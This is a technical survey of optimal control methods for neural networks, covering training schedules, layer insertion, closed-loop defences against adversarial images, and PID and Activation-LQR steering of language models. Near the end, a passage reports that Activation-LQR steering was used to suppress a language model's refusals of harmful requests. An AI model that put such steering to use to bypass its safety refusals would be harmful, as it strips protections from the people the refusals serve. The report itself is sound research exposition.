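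These schedules change how fast the error falls with longer training. Bordelon and Mori measure the excess error, the part above the level set by noise and missing features, which falls as a power of T. For a = 3.5 and b = 2, the exponent is 0.56 with the best constant rate and 0.71 with the best schedule. Training for 100 times as many steps divides the excess error by about 13 with the constant rate and 27 with the schedule. For a = 3.5 and b = 5, the exponents are 1/3 and 1/2, and the same increase in steps divides the excess error by 4.6 and 10. Rates that decay as a power of t give no better exponent than constant rates, even with the best choice of power.

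The schedule requires knowing T in advance, since someone who may stop training at any time can't put off noise reduction until the end. Increasing the batch size during training reduces the number of steps needed in the easy phase, though not the number of examples.

Bordelon and Mori compare the theory with real networks. An image classifier behaved as in the hard phase, with the same best starting rate for short and long training, provided the rate dropped at the end. GPT-2-style language models behaved as in the easy phase, and their best rate changed with the length of training. These results support the prediction of how the best rate depends on T, but they do not prove that the derived schedules are optimal for those networks.

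### Reducing a network to a few summary variables

Unlike the random feature model, whose features are fixed, most networks also learn their features. A control problem that tracked every weight of such a network would have far too many states. Physicists avoid this with teacher-student models, in which a fixed teacher network labels random inputs and a student network learns from those labels.

Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2024), in *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory*, use a two-layer student whose inputs are N independent Gaussian numbers. Let wₖ be the weight vector of the student's hidden unit k, and w*ₜ the vector of the teacher for task t. The student's generalisation error depends on the first-layer weights only through the overlaps

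Qₖₕ = wₖ·wₕ/N and Mₖₜ = wₖ·w*ₜ/N.

The overlaps fully determine the average error because they determine the distribution of the weighted sums reaching the hidden units. For Gaussian inputs, these sums are also Gaussian, and the overlaps are their variances and covariances. With a linear student and a linear teacher, for example, the generalisation error is ½(Q − 2M + S), where S = w*·w*/N is constant, so the error depends on the student's N weights only through Q and M.

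Each training step uses a fresh random example, so the overlaps fluctuate. When N is very large, the fluctuations average out and the overlaps follow an ordinary differential equation, dq/dα = f(q, u), where q contains the overlaps and the second-layer weights, u is the schedule, and α is the number of training steps divided by N. For two tasks and two hidden units, q has 12 components. Mori and colleagues found that the equation closely matched a simulated student with N = 20,000.

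The cost is the average generalisation error over all tasks at the end of training. Pontryagin's principle then gives a procedure for finding the schedule:

1. Guess a schedule and compute q forward in time.
2. Compute the costate backward in time, starting from the gradient of the final error with respect to q.
3. At every moment, choose the u that minimises the product of the costate and f(q, u).
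4. Repeat with the new schedule until it stops changing.

If u is the choice between two tasks, step 3 means comparing one number per task at each moment and picking the task with the smaller number. Saad and Rattray used a closely related method for learning rates in 1997.

### Learning a new task without losing the old one

A network that learns a second task often forgets the first, because the new training overwrites weights the first task needs. Practitioners counter this by replaying examples of the first task, and Mori and colleagues asked when to replay them. Their student network first learned task 1 almost perfectly, to a loss of about 10⁻⁶, and then had 25 units of training time for task 2.

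The best schedule began with a "focus" phase on the new task alone, followed by a "revision" phase that mixed both tasks. The revision phase started roughly when the loss on the new task had fallen to that on the old one. Within this phase, a random mixture performed about as well as the computed sequence. Spreading the same amount of replay randomly over the whole period did worse, so the benefit came mainly from the initial focus phase.

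Without replay, the final error was highest when the two tasks were moderately similar. With the best schedule it was lowest there, at a similarity γ of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Less similar tasks need a longer focus phase, which leaves less time for revision. For very similar tasks, the second-layer weights take a long time to separate. Mori and colleagues derive the time scale of this separation as

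α = 3π/(η(π − 6 arcsin(γ/2))),

where η is the learning rate. For η = 1, this gives about 4 units of time at γ = 0.3 and about 28 at γ = 0.9, which is longer than the 25 units available.

When Mori and colleagues optimised the learning rate together with the task order, the rate fell sharply during the focus phase, then jumped between two curves, one for each task, during revision. This jointly optimised schedule beat mixed replay with the usual exponential or power-law decay of the learning rate. But when the student had to learn both tasks from scratch, the optimal order was only marginally better than a random mixture.

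They also tested the simplified rule (focus first, then random revision) on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Training without replay worked best when the second task had few examples, and mixed replay became competitive when it had more. The simplified rule came close to the better of the two in each case and performed best overall. It requires only an estimate of the error on each task, which held-out examples can provide.

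### Difficulty, dropout and noise

In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) apply the same method to other parts of the training schedule, such as the order of easy and hard examples. In their model, some inputs determine the label and the rest are irrelevant. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and vary strongly in hard ones. The student is trained on equal numbers of easy and hard examples.

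With a constant learning rate and weak regularisation, the best order was easy, hard, then easy again. Going from hard to easy gave better alignment with the teacher, while going from easy to hard left smaller weights on the irrelevant inputs. The mixed order balanced these effects, and it also beat both simple orders for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with added clutter. But when Mignacco and Mori optimised the learning rate as well, going from easy to hard was best in every setting they tried.

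A second application is dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training so that they do not all pick up the same noise. The best schedule uses no dropout at first, while the units quickly align with the teacher, and then gradually increases it. When the labels are noisier, the best schedule starts dropout earlier and makes it stronger.

The third is a network that removes noise from its input. In the model, varying the noise level during training improved on constant noise by about 10–30%. These percentages are the extra reduction in error divided by the total reduction under constant noise, not cuts in the remaining error. For handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, Mignacco and Mori estimated the average image and the spread of each digit and used these estimates to compute a schedule, which gave improvements of up to 40%.

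In the synthetic model, the noise usually fell first and rose towards the end, but for the digits it rose first and then fell. Copying the synthetic schedule to the digits would therefore have changed the noise in the wrong direction at both the start and the end. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) extends the approach to choosing which inputs to label. It describes training with two summary variables, the student's alignment with the teacher and the squared length of the student's weight vector.

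These results depend on the strong assumptions that the input dimension is very large compared with the number of hidden units and that the student sees each example only once. Mori and colleagues also use simple data, with independent Gaussian inputs, and do not model differences in difficulty between tasks. Computing the overlap M requires the teacher's weights, and anyone who had those could copy them instead of training a student. For real tasks, the theory therefore mostly suggests rules to test. Mori and colleagues also point out that Pontryagin's principle is only a necessary condition, so the computed schedule may not be the best one even within the model.

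### A learning rate computed from current performance

The teacher-student schedules are open-loop controls. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, derive a feedback law instead. Their motivation is how people and animals regulate their own learning, but they model the learner as a neural network. Its weights follow dw/dt = μ∇P(w), where P is performance and μ is the learning rate. The learner maximises

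∫₀ᵀ (P(w) − βμ²) dt,

where β sets the cost of learning quickly. The solution is

μ(t) = √((P(T) − P(t))/β).

Njaradi and colleagues derive βμ² = P(T) − P(t) from Bellman's equation, but it also follows from Pontryagin's principle. With costate p, the Hamiltonian to maximise is H = P − βμ² + μp·∇P. At the maximum, p·∇P = 2βμ, so H = P + βμ². The problem does not depend explicitly on time, so H is constant along the optimal path. There is no terminal cost, so the costate is zero at the end, which gives μ(T) = 0 and H = P(T). Equating the two expressions for H gives βμ² = P(T) − P(t).

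The rule needs no teacher and applies to networks of any depth, provided their activation functions are smooth. It requires the final performance P(T), which the learner has to predict. The formula alone cannot correct a bad prediction, so a learner that expects no improvement sets its rate to zero and does not improve. In the simulations, predictions within 20% of the true value still gave better results than the best constant rate.

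Njaradi and colleagues found that the formula matched a numerically optimised schedule in a teacher-student test. On MNIST, where random batches of examples made the measured performance noisy, the formula's schedule still beat a constant rate. The rate falls for a different reason than in the single-weight example. The equation for w has no noise, and slowing down helps only because learning is penalised and less time remains to benefit from it.

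### Layers as time, weights as controls

The schedules above control how an algorithm changes the weights. The weights themselves can also be the controls if the layers of the network play the role of time. Li and Hao write the calculation in layer t, for training example s, as

xₛ,ₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₛ,ₜ, θₜ),

where x is the list of activations and θₜ the weights of the layer. Training minimises

J(θ) = (1/S) Σₛ Φₛ(xₛ,T) + (1/S) Σₛ Σₜ Lₜ(xₛ,ₜ, θₜ).

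The first term, the training error, is the terminal cost. The second is an optional running cost, such as a penalty on large weights. Each example follows its own trajectory through the layers, but all examples share the same controls.

Ordinary training already computes the costate. For example, if two layers each multiply their input by one weight, with x₀ = 1, θ₀ = 2 and θ₁ = 3, the activations are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 6. If the target is 5 and the loss is ½(x₂ − 5)², the costate at the output is p₂ = x₂ − 5 = 1. One layer back, it is p₁ = θ₁p₂ = 3. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights are then p₂x₁ = 2 for θ₁ and p₁x₀ = 3 for θ₀.

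This is backpropagation, the standard method for computing how a network's loss depends on its weights. In general, the costate in layer t is the derivative of the total cost with respect to that layer's activations, up to sign. Aghili and Mula (2020), in *Depth-Adaptive Neural Networks from the Optimal Control viewpoint*, trace the connection to work by LeCun and by Pineda in 1988.

Pontryagin's principle can require more than a zero gradient. At an optimum, each layer's weights must maximize the Hamiltonian summed over all examples. Li and Hao show that the two conditions are equivalent if the layers are differentiable, the Hamiltonian is concave in the weights and the optimal weights do not lie on the boundary of the allowed set. Their discrete version of the principle also assumes that the outputs a layer can produce from a given input form a convex set, which is not the case when weights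 are restricted to −1 and 1.

The method of successive approximations is a training algorithm based on Pontryagin's maximum principle. It computes the activations forward and the costates backward, then chooses new weights for each layer by maximising that layer's Hamiltonian. Because it never differentiates with respect to the weights, it also suits networks whose weights can take only a few values, where a small gradient step would usually lead to a forbidden value.

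The basic method can diverge, because changing the weights also changes the activations and costates used to choose them. Li and Hao prove that the change in cost is at most a sum of penalties for how much each layer's behaviour changes, minus the total gain in the Hamiltonians. The cost can therefore rise despite a large gain if the new weights alter the layers too much. This estimate does not require the convexity assumption, so it also covers discrete weights. Li and Hao report competitive accuracy for networks with two or three possible weight values, and many weights in the three-valued networks ended up at zero.

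### An early case with time-varying weights

Farotimi, Dembo and Kailath, in *Neural Network Weight Matrix Synthesis Using Optimal Control Techniques* (1989), also used weights as controls, but over the running time of a network without layers. Their network follows

dz/dt = −z + W(t)g(z),

where z holds the activations, g limits each neuron's output to between −1 and 1, and the weight matrix W may change while the network runs. The aim was to restore stored patterns from corrupted versions. To find one weight sequence for all patterns, they ran a copy of the network for each pattern and forced all copies to share the same W(t).

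The cost rewards correlation between the activations and the desired patterns and penalises large weights. It also contains a term that cancels the awkward parts of the costate equation, so that the costate stays constant at minus the desired pattern. This gives an explicit solution,

Wᵢⱼ(t) = β Σᵣ θᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ g(zⱼ⁽ʳ⁾(t)),

where θ⁽ʳ⁾ is the r-th desired pattern, z⁽ʳ⁾ the state of its copy and β a positive constant. If the outputs g(z) already equal the desired patterns, the formula becomes the fixed rule that Hopfield had proposed for storing patterns. Farotimi and colleagues therefore regard Hopfield's matrix as one point on the optimal weight trajectory.

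The method was tested on 14 eight-bit patterns with 21 wrong bits in total. The network corrected them in two time steps and performed better than with Hopfield's rule. However, the weights were computed from these same corrupted patterns, and tests on others were still under way, so the result concerns only training error.

### Estimating where a network needs another layer

If layers are points in time, choosing the number of layers resembles choosing the step size in a numerical simulation. Krishnanunni, Scott and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation*, use this comparison to decide where to add a layer. They start from a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input:

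xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + hₜσ(Wₜxₜ + bₜ).

Here σ is the activation function and b holds the biases, which are constants added before σ is applied. As the steps hₜ shrink toward zero, the network approaches the differential equation dx/dt = σ(W(t)x + b(t)), whose weights vary continuously with depth. This continuous network is the ideal to which the actual one is compared.

The actual network stores weights and biases only at a few depths t₁, t₂, …, and interpolates linearly between them. Its weights can therefore follow any chain of straight segments between these depths, while the ideal weights may curve within each interval. The network calculates the activations between neighbouring depths in K small steps.

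To estimate the effect of this restriction on the loss, Krishnanunni and colleagues adapt the dual-weighted residual method, which engineers use to decide where a simulation grid needs refinement. It combines two factors for each interval: how far the ideal weights bend away from a straight line, and how strongly the loss responds to weight changes there. The costate supplies the second factor. Their formula for the difference in loss is

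J(ideal) − J(actual) = Σₙ ½(ρₙʷ + ρₙᵇ) + R,

with one pair of terms for each interval n between neighbouring stored depths. The weight term is

ρₙʷ = −Σₛ ∫ (W − Ŵ)·[∂σ/∂W]ᵀzₛ dt,

where the integral runs over the interval, W is the ideal weight curve and zₛ the costate for training example s. The term for biases has the same form. The remainder R comes from approximating an integral in the proof by the average of its two end values.

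Ŵ can be any piecewise linear weight curve. The actual network is at an optimum among such curves, so a small piecewise linear change in its weights has no first-order effect on the loss. Only the curved part of the difference between the ideal and actual weights contributes to the sum.

Taking the largest values within each interval turns the formula into a bound:

|J(ideal) − J(actual)| ≤ Σₙ Bₙ + |R|.

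The weight part of Bₙ is ½hₙdₙgₙ, where hₙ is the length of the interval, dₙ is the largest distance between W and Ŵ, and gₙ is the sum over the examples of the largest sensitivity of each example's loss. For a suitable Ŵ, dₙ is at most hₙ²/8 times the largest second derivative of W.

For example, suppose a single ideal weight follows W(t) = t² between depths 0 and 1. A straight line through the end points differs from it by at most 1/4, at the midpoint. Storing another value at the midpoint reduces the largest difference to 1/16. Each half is also half as long as the original interval, so if the sensitivity stays the same, each half contributes one eighth as much to the bound, and together they contribute a quarter as much.

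The method begins with three hidden layers and adds one at a time:

1. Train the network, then hold its input and output layers fixed.
2. Estimate Bₙ for every interval.
3. Insert a layer at the midpoint of the interval with the largest estimate, with the average of its neighbours' weights and biases.
4. Train again, and continue as long as the loss on validation data does not rise.
5. Release the input and output layers and train the best network once more.

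The averaged weights lie on the existing straight segment, so the new layer leaves the weight curve unchanged and training continues from almost the same network.

The program computes an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. It leaves out R, and because the ideal weights are unknown, it estimates their second derivatives from the stored weights of the actual network. The theorem also assumes that the differential equation is solved exactly and that the weights are at an optimum of the training loss. The program instead uses K = 4 steps per interval and keeps the weights with the lowest validation loss, which may not be at such an optimum.

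### Results on a test function and on fluid flow

Krishnanunni and colleagues first trained networks with five neurons per layer to reproduce a smooth function of two variables. The second, harder problem was to reconstruct the initial vorticity, or local rotation, of a two-dimensional flow from measurements taken at ten points half a unit of time later. The flow follows the Navier–Stokes equations, and the network outputs 50 coefficients that describe the initial vorticity field. It learned from 700 examples with 1% noise added to the measurements and was tested on 300 others.

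| Method | Function: mean squared test error | Time | Flow: relative test error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated-error insertion | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 min | 0.161 | 9 min |
| Same method, stopped earlier | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 14 min | 0.165 | 5 min |
| Conventional network, same final depth | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 min | 0.166 | 3 min |
| Net2DeeperNet (layer at a random position) | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 min | 0.171 | 2 min |
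| "Random" insertion | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 min | 0.170 | 1 min |
| Forward Thinking (layer-by-layer training) | 71 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 min | 0.172 | 30 s |

On the test function, the method reduced the error to about a quarter of the conventional network's, but training took five times as long. On the flow problem, the error was 3% lower and training took three times as long. The flow error of 0.161 is a squared ratio, so the reconstruction typically misses by about 40% of the field's size. Ten measurements can't determine 50 coefficients without further knowledge, so missing information may cause much of the remaining error, and adding layers can't supply it.

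The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing each new layer's position by estimated error. The conventional network has no interpolated weights or intermediate steps, so it differs from the new method in more than how it reached its depth. The "random" method has the same architecture as the new method but, despite its name, inserts each layer where the estimated error is smallest. The results therefore show that inserting layers where the estimate is largest works better than inserting them where it is smallest, but they don't include a comparison with random placement. All methods started from the best of 20 random initialisations, and the results include no measure of variation between repeated runs.

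Krishnanunni and colleagues also compared their estimate with the "true" gap on the test function and found close agreement. But they did not know the ideal network's loss, so they assumed it was about zero and used the actual network's loss as the gap.

### The gap that the estimate covers

The network's expected loss on new examples is the sum of three parts:

- the ideal network's average loss on the training examples;
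- the actual network's average loss on those examples minus the ideal network's;
- the actual network's expected loss on new examples minus its average loss on the training examples.

The bound concerns only the second part. The first can be large if the layers are too narrow or the inputs lack information. The third depends on how well the training examples represent their source, and the weight curves and costates in the bound contain no information about new examples. Krishnanunni and colleagues measure performance on new examples separately, with their test set.

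Aghili and Mula also add layers during training, but their analysis covers part of what is missing by combining the error from the limited number of steps with the error from using a sample in place of the full distribution. Their final bound holds with a certain probability. Several of its constants are hard to estimate, so it can guide how the network is refined but does not give a number to check.

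Neither analysis includes a plant. The state in their equations is the network's activations, which pass through the layers once for each input. In a feedback loop, the network's own commands can lead to plant states unlike any training example. The loss is also an average, so it does not limit the largest command error. Even if the gap were zero, the network would only match the ideal network's average loss on the training examples.

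## Correcting a network's internal activity while it runs

After training, a network applies the same weights to every input, so the weights act as open-loop controls. Some researchers leave the weights fixed and add a correction uₜ, chosen for each input, to the activations of each layer t. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) did this for image classifiers in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control*, aiming to reduce the deviation hₜ − h̄ₜ between layer t's activations for a tampered or noisy image and those for the clean one.

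### A cost that needs no label

Neither the correct label nor the clean image is available at run time, so the deviation can't be measured directly. Chen and colleagues instead measure how far the activations lie from those that clean images usually produce. They rely on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real images occupy a low-dimensional region (a manifold) of the space of all possible images. The activations these images produce occupy a similar region in each layer, and a perturbation that fools a classifier tends to push the activations out of it.

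To locate the region, Chen and colleagues recorded the network's activations at five points for 5,000 clean training images. At each point they fitted an embedding function Eₜ, which compresses the activations into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them. The linear version projects onto the directions in which clean activations vary most. The nonlinear version is an autoencoder, a small network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. Both versions reconstruct clean activations well and unusual ones badly.

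The corrections minimise

J = Σₜ [ ‖Eₜ(hₜ) − hₜ‖² + uₜᵀRuₜ ],

where the matrix R sets the price of large corrections. The terminal cost is zero because it would need the label.

### Solving the problem for every image

Solving Bellman's equation is infeasible here because a layer has thousands of activations, so Chen and colleagues use Pontryagin's conditions instead. Their solver starts with all corrections uₜ at zero. It then repeatedly runs a forward pass to compute the activations, runs a backward pass to compute the costates, starting from zero at the output, and adjusts each uₜ slightly to increase its layer's Hamiltonian. The network classifies the image with the final corrections applied.

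The procedure resembles training, except that it adjusts the corrections instead of the weights, and each repetition takes about as much computation as one training step. Chen and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 repetitions and kept the number that worked best. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the method with five repetitions in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, and classifying an image took 59 times as long as without the correction.

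Chen and colleagues call the method closed-loop because the corrections depend on the input. But for any one image, the solver produces an open-loop plan for all layers. If nothing disturbs the activations between layers, an exact plan gives the same corrections as a feedback law.

### The error theorem

Chen and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified network with linear layers, hₜ₊₁ = θₜ(hₜ + uₜ), whose clean activations lie in a flat subspace. Each correction minimises the cost of its own layer,

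½‖Qₜ(hₜ + uₜ)‖² + ½c‖uₜ‖²,

where Qₜ keeps only the part of a vector that is perpendicular to the clean subspace. If that part has size a in some direction, the best correction is −a/(1 + c), which leaves αa with α = c/(1 + c). The cost ignores movement within the subspace, so the correction there is zero.

Now split the perturbation of the input into an off-manifold part z⊥ and an on-manifold part z∥. If every layer is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, the squared error after t layers is exactly

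‖hₜ − h̄ₜ‖² = α²ᵗ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖².

For example, suppose c = 0.25, which gives α = 0.2, and the initial error is 0.3 off the manifold and 0.1 on it. The squared error starts at 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1. It falls to 0.0036 + 0.01 = 0.0136 after one layer and to 0.000144 + 0.01, or about 0.0101, after two. Only the off-manifold part shrinks, so adding layers or lowering c cannot bring the total below 0.01.

For other linear layers, the theorem gives an upper bound:

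‖hₜ − h̄ₜ‖² ≤ G² [ α²ᵗ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖² + γ‖z‖²( γα²(1 − αᵗ⁻¹)² + 2(α − αᵗ) ) ].

G is the most that the first t layers together can stretch a vector. To find γ, let θ̄ be the product of the first s layers and κ the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch. Then γ is the largest value of (1 + κ²)‖I − θ̄ᵀθ̄‖ over all s up to t. For orthogonal layers, γ is zero, but the bound loosens quickly as the layers become less orthogonal. If both layers in the example also stretch every vector by 10%, the true squared error is 0.015 and the bound is about 0.062.

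The theorem covers corrections chosen one layer at a time. It does not cover the iterative solver, which optimises all layers together. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on a real, nonlinear network, and against one of the perturbations below (PGD, size 2), the iterative solver reached 50% accuracy while the layer-by-layer version reached 4%.

### Results on perturbed images

The main test used ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. The perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 2, 4 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. FGSM takes one step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and PGD takes many small steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted label. The manifold attack searches only among images that a generative model of clean images can produce.

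| Perturbation | Size | Accuracy without correction (%) | With linear embedding (%) | With autoencoders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92 | 88 | 89 |
| Manifold attack | 8 | 1 | 78 | 81 |
| FGSM | 2 | 21 | 56 | 56 |
| FGSM | 8 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| PGD | 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| PGD | 4 | 0 | 31 | 19 |
| PGD | 8 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 8 | 0 | 76 | 79 |

The correction lowers accuracy on clean images by three to four percentage points because the embedding functions do not reproduce clean activations perfectly. Against PGD at size 8, accuracy is 11% or 2%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

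The gains were smaller for a network already trained on PGD-perturbed images. Its accuracy against PGD at size 8 rose from 40% to 46%, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 83% to 80%.

The result for the manifold attack looks surprising, since the theorem offers no protection against on-manifold errors. Chen and colleagues attribute it to their imperfect embeddings. In their measurements, the off-manifold difference between an attacked image and its clean version was zero at the input but 0.055 at the last measured layer, where the correction could act on it.

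### Attacks that take the correction into account

The perturbations in these tests were designed without knowledge of the correction. Chen and colleagues argued that an attacker who knew about it would need a perturbation with zero reconstruction error in every layer, and that finding one would take an extremely large amount of computation.

Croce and colleagues reject this argument because an image can still be mislabeled when the corrections are not zero. They trained their own ResNet-20 with a linear embedding and first repeated the original kind of test, computing PGD perturbations of size 2 for the uncorrected network. Accuracy with the correction was 34.5%, compared with the published 50%.

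They then attacked the corrected network. Differentiating through the whole iterative solver is difficult, so they treated the final corrections as constants and differentiated only the last forward pass. Attacks using this approximate gradient removed most of the protection at the smallest perturbation size, reducing accuracy to 9.5% with the same number of PGD steps and to 5.6% with a stronger version of PGD.

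The linear theorem is consistent with this outcome, because an attacker who knows the clean subspace can put the whole perturbation inside it. In the worked example, the squared error from a perturbation of the same total length would then stay at 0.1 through every layer.

Croce and colleagues evaluated eight other defences that adapt at run time. One of them, by Kang and colleagues, passes the image's features through a differential equation with Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points, so that small changes should die out. Its published accuracy under attack was 57.8%, compared with 53.9% for the classifier it was built on. With better-chosen perturbations, Croce and colleagues measured only 52.2%, so the equation's stability did not make the label more robust.

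### Curved manifolds and wider margins

In *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) extend the error estimate to networks with nonlinear activation functions and curved manifolds. They also replace the solver with a faster one based on the method of successive approximations, which Li and Hao had used to train weights. They train the autoencoders on the corrected network's classification loss in addition to the reconstruction error.

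The 2022 paper also analyses the classifier's margin, the distance from a data point to the boundary where the label changes. It considers a special case in which only the input is corrected and large corrections are not penalised. The best correction then replaces each input with the nearest point on the manifold.

For example, suppose all clean data in the plane lie on the horizontal axis, with one class around (−1, 0) and the other around (1, 0), and the classifier has learned the boundary y = 0.1x. It labels the clean data correctly, but the boundary passes within 0.1 of (1, 0), so a small vertical push changes the label. If every input is moved to the nearest point on the axis before classification, vertical pushes have no effect, and the boundary becomes the line x = 0, at a distance of 1 from (1, 0). The correction does nothing against horizontal pushes, so the gain depends on the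 classes being far apart along the manifold, here the horizontal axis.

### PID steering of language models

Researchers correct a language model's activations to change what it writes. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through all layers. In activation steering, researchers collect prompts with and without some property, such as toxicity, and compute the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this difference to the activations when the model later runs moves the text towards or away from the property.

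Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, observe that common steering methods amount to proportional control, and they add the integral and derivative terms of a PID controller. The layers again play the role of time. The error in layer k is

r(k) = average activations on desired prompts − average activations on undesired prompts,

and the correction is

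u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ Σⱼ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1)),

where the sum runs over the earlier layers. In the version they use against toxicity, the corrections to earlier layers are already active when they measure r(k).

The stability analysis assumes that the average error e(k) follows a linear equation,

e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k).

A(k) is the layer's average Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. The disturbance w(k) contains the differences between prompts. Suppose A(k) = 1, w(k) = 0.1 and Kₚ = 0.5. Proportional control alone gives e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + 0.1, so the error settles at 0.2 rather than zero. With an integral term added at Kᵢ = 0.1, an error that starts at 1 falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, then overshoots to about −0.16 before converging to zero. The derivative term reduces such overshoot.

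The proof for proportional-integral control requires a bound M on the size of A(k) and a number q below 1 that bounds the size of (1 − Kₚ)A(k). If q + M·Kᵢ is below 1, the error is input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded disturbances cause only bounded errors. The integral term also cancels the part of the disturbance that a correction in the previous layer can reach. Adding a derivative term preserves stability if its gain is small enough. These conditions can restrict the gains to a narrow range. If the layers can amplify an error fivefold, Kₚ has to lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and Kᵢ must be below 0.2 even when q is 0.

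Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and averaged the results over ten runs. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B. The best earlier method reached 0.68% and 1.21%. For Gemma2-2B, the gap between the two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

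Although the title includes the word "feedback", the method adds the same vectors u(k) whatever a user writes, because they come from averages over the training prompts. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) therefore describe PID steering as effectively open-loop.

### Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues measure the error while the model runs. Let vₖ be the average difference between desired and undesired prompts in layer k, scaled to length 1, and let μₖ be its original length. The feature strength of the current activations hₖ is the projection vₖ·hₖ. The target is λμₖ, where the user chooses λ, and the error is

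aₖ = λμₖ − vₖ·hₖ.

The correction, which they call Activation-LQR, is

uₖ = aₖKₖvₖ.

The matrix Kₖ is the gain of a linear-quadratic regulator. To obtain it, Skifstad and colleagues compute each layer's Jacobian Aₖ at the average activations of the desired prompts, then solve the Riccati equation backward through the layers. The gains therefore reflect how a correction in one layer affects later ones. Since Kₖvₖ is a fixed vector, each correction at run time only requires measuring aₖ and scaling that vector. Computing the Jacobians takes the most computation, but it is done only once, in advance.

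Reusing the same gains for every prompt assumes that a layer's Jacobian changes little from one prompt to another. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, using a score that equals 1 when the dominant directions coincide. The score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers it was around 0.5, even for prompts on similar subjects, so the assumption is only roughly true there.

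Their theorem bounds the deviation δₖ of the activations from the average trajectory:

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖‖δ₁‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ ( ‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖² ).

Φₖ,ᵢ is the product of the matrices A − K from layer i to layer k − 1. The vector εᵢ arises because an average of trajectories is not a trajectory of the network, and Lᵢ measures how strongly the layer curves. If every A − K at least halves a deviation, every εᵢ has length at most 0.1, and curvature is negligible, then the deviation eventually falls to about 0.2 or less.

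This bound does not strictly cover the method, for two reasons. First, the theorem assumes a correction of −Kₖδₖ, which responds to every component of the deviation, but the actual law responds only to the component along vₖ, so the matrix governing the deviation is A − Kvvᵀ instead of A − K. If a layer doubles deviations perpendicular to v, the actual law does not counteract the doubling. Second, Skifstad and colleagues estimate Lᵢ as the largest value in a sample of runs. The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but a new prompt could produce a larger value of Lᵢ than the estimate.

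Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that uses their live error signal, which helps separate the benefit of measuring the error from the benefit of the optimal gains. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a second language model predicts the text, so higher perplexity usually means less natural writing.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | PID steering | PID with live signal | Activation-LQR |
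|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Toxic text (%) | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| | Perplexity | 8.95 | 8.20 | 11.68 | 12.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Toxic text (%) | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| | Perplexity | 6.74 | 7.59 | 8.10 | 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Toxic text (%) | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| | Perplexity | 8.30 | 8.99 | 8.17 | 9.01 |

Activation-LQR produced the least toxic text in all three models, but with higher perplexity. On Qwen-2.5-14B, most of the improvement over PID steering came from the live signal. On the other two models, the live signal alone made little difference.

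The truthfulness test used questions that invite common misconceptions, and another language model judged the answers. Steering towards "truthful" activations raised Qwen-2.5-14B's share of truthful answers from 55% to 81%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 78.8 to 71.7. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the share of truthful answers rose from 57% to 87%, while the MMLU score fell from 82.8 to 75.4.

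### From a tracked signal to an output or a plant

These theorems show that an internal signal stays near its target if the layers are linear or nearly linear and the disturbances are bounded. Even a perfect correction only restores the network's usual answer, which can be wrong. The uncorrected ResNet-20 misclassifies 8% of clean images.

In language models, correcting internal activity may not even produce the intended change in behaviour. Skifstad and colleagues used Activation-LQR to suppress Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests. The model stopped refusing altogether, but only 14% of its responses complied.

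In a learned controller, the difference between the corrected command and the reference command has two parts: the corrected command's difference from the network's usual command in that state, and the usual command's own error, e(x). The correction can reduce only the first. If it brings the command to within 0.01 of the usual one, but the usual one is off by 0.3, the plant can still receive a command that is off by 0.31.

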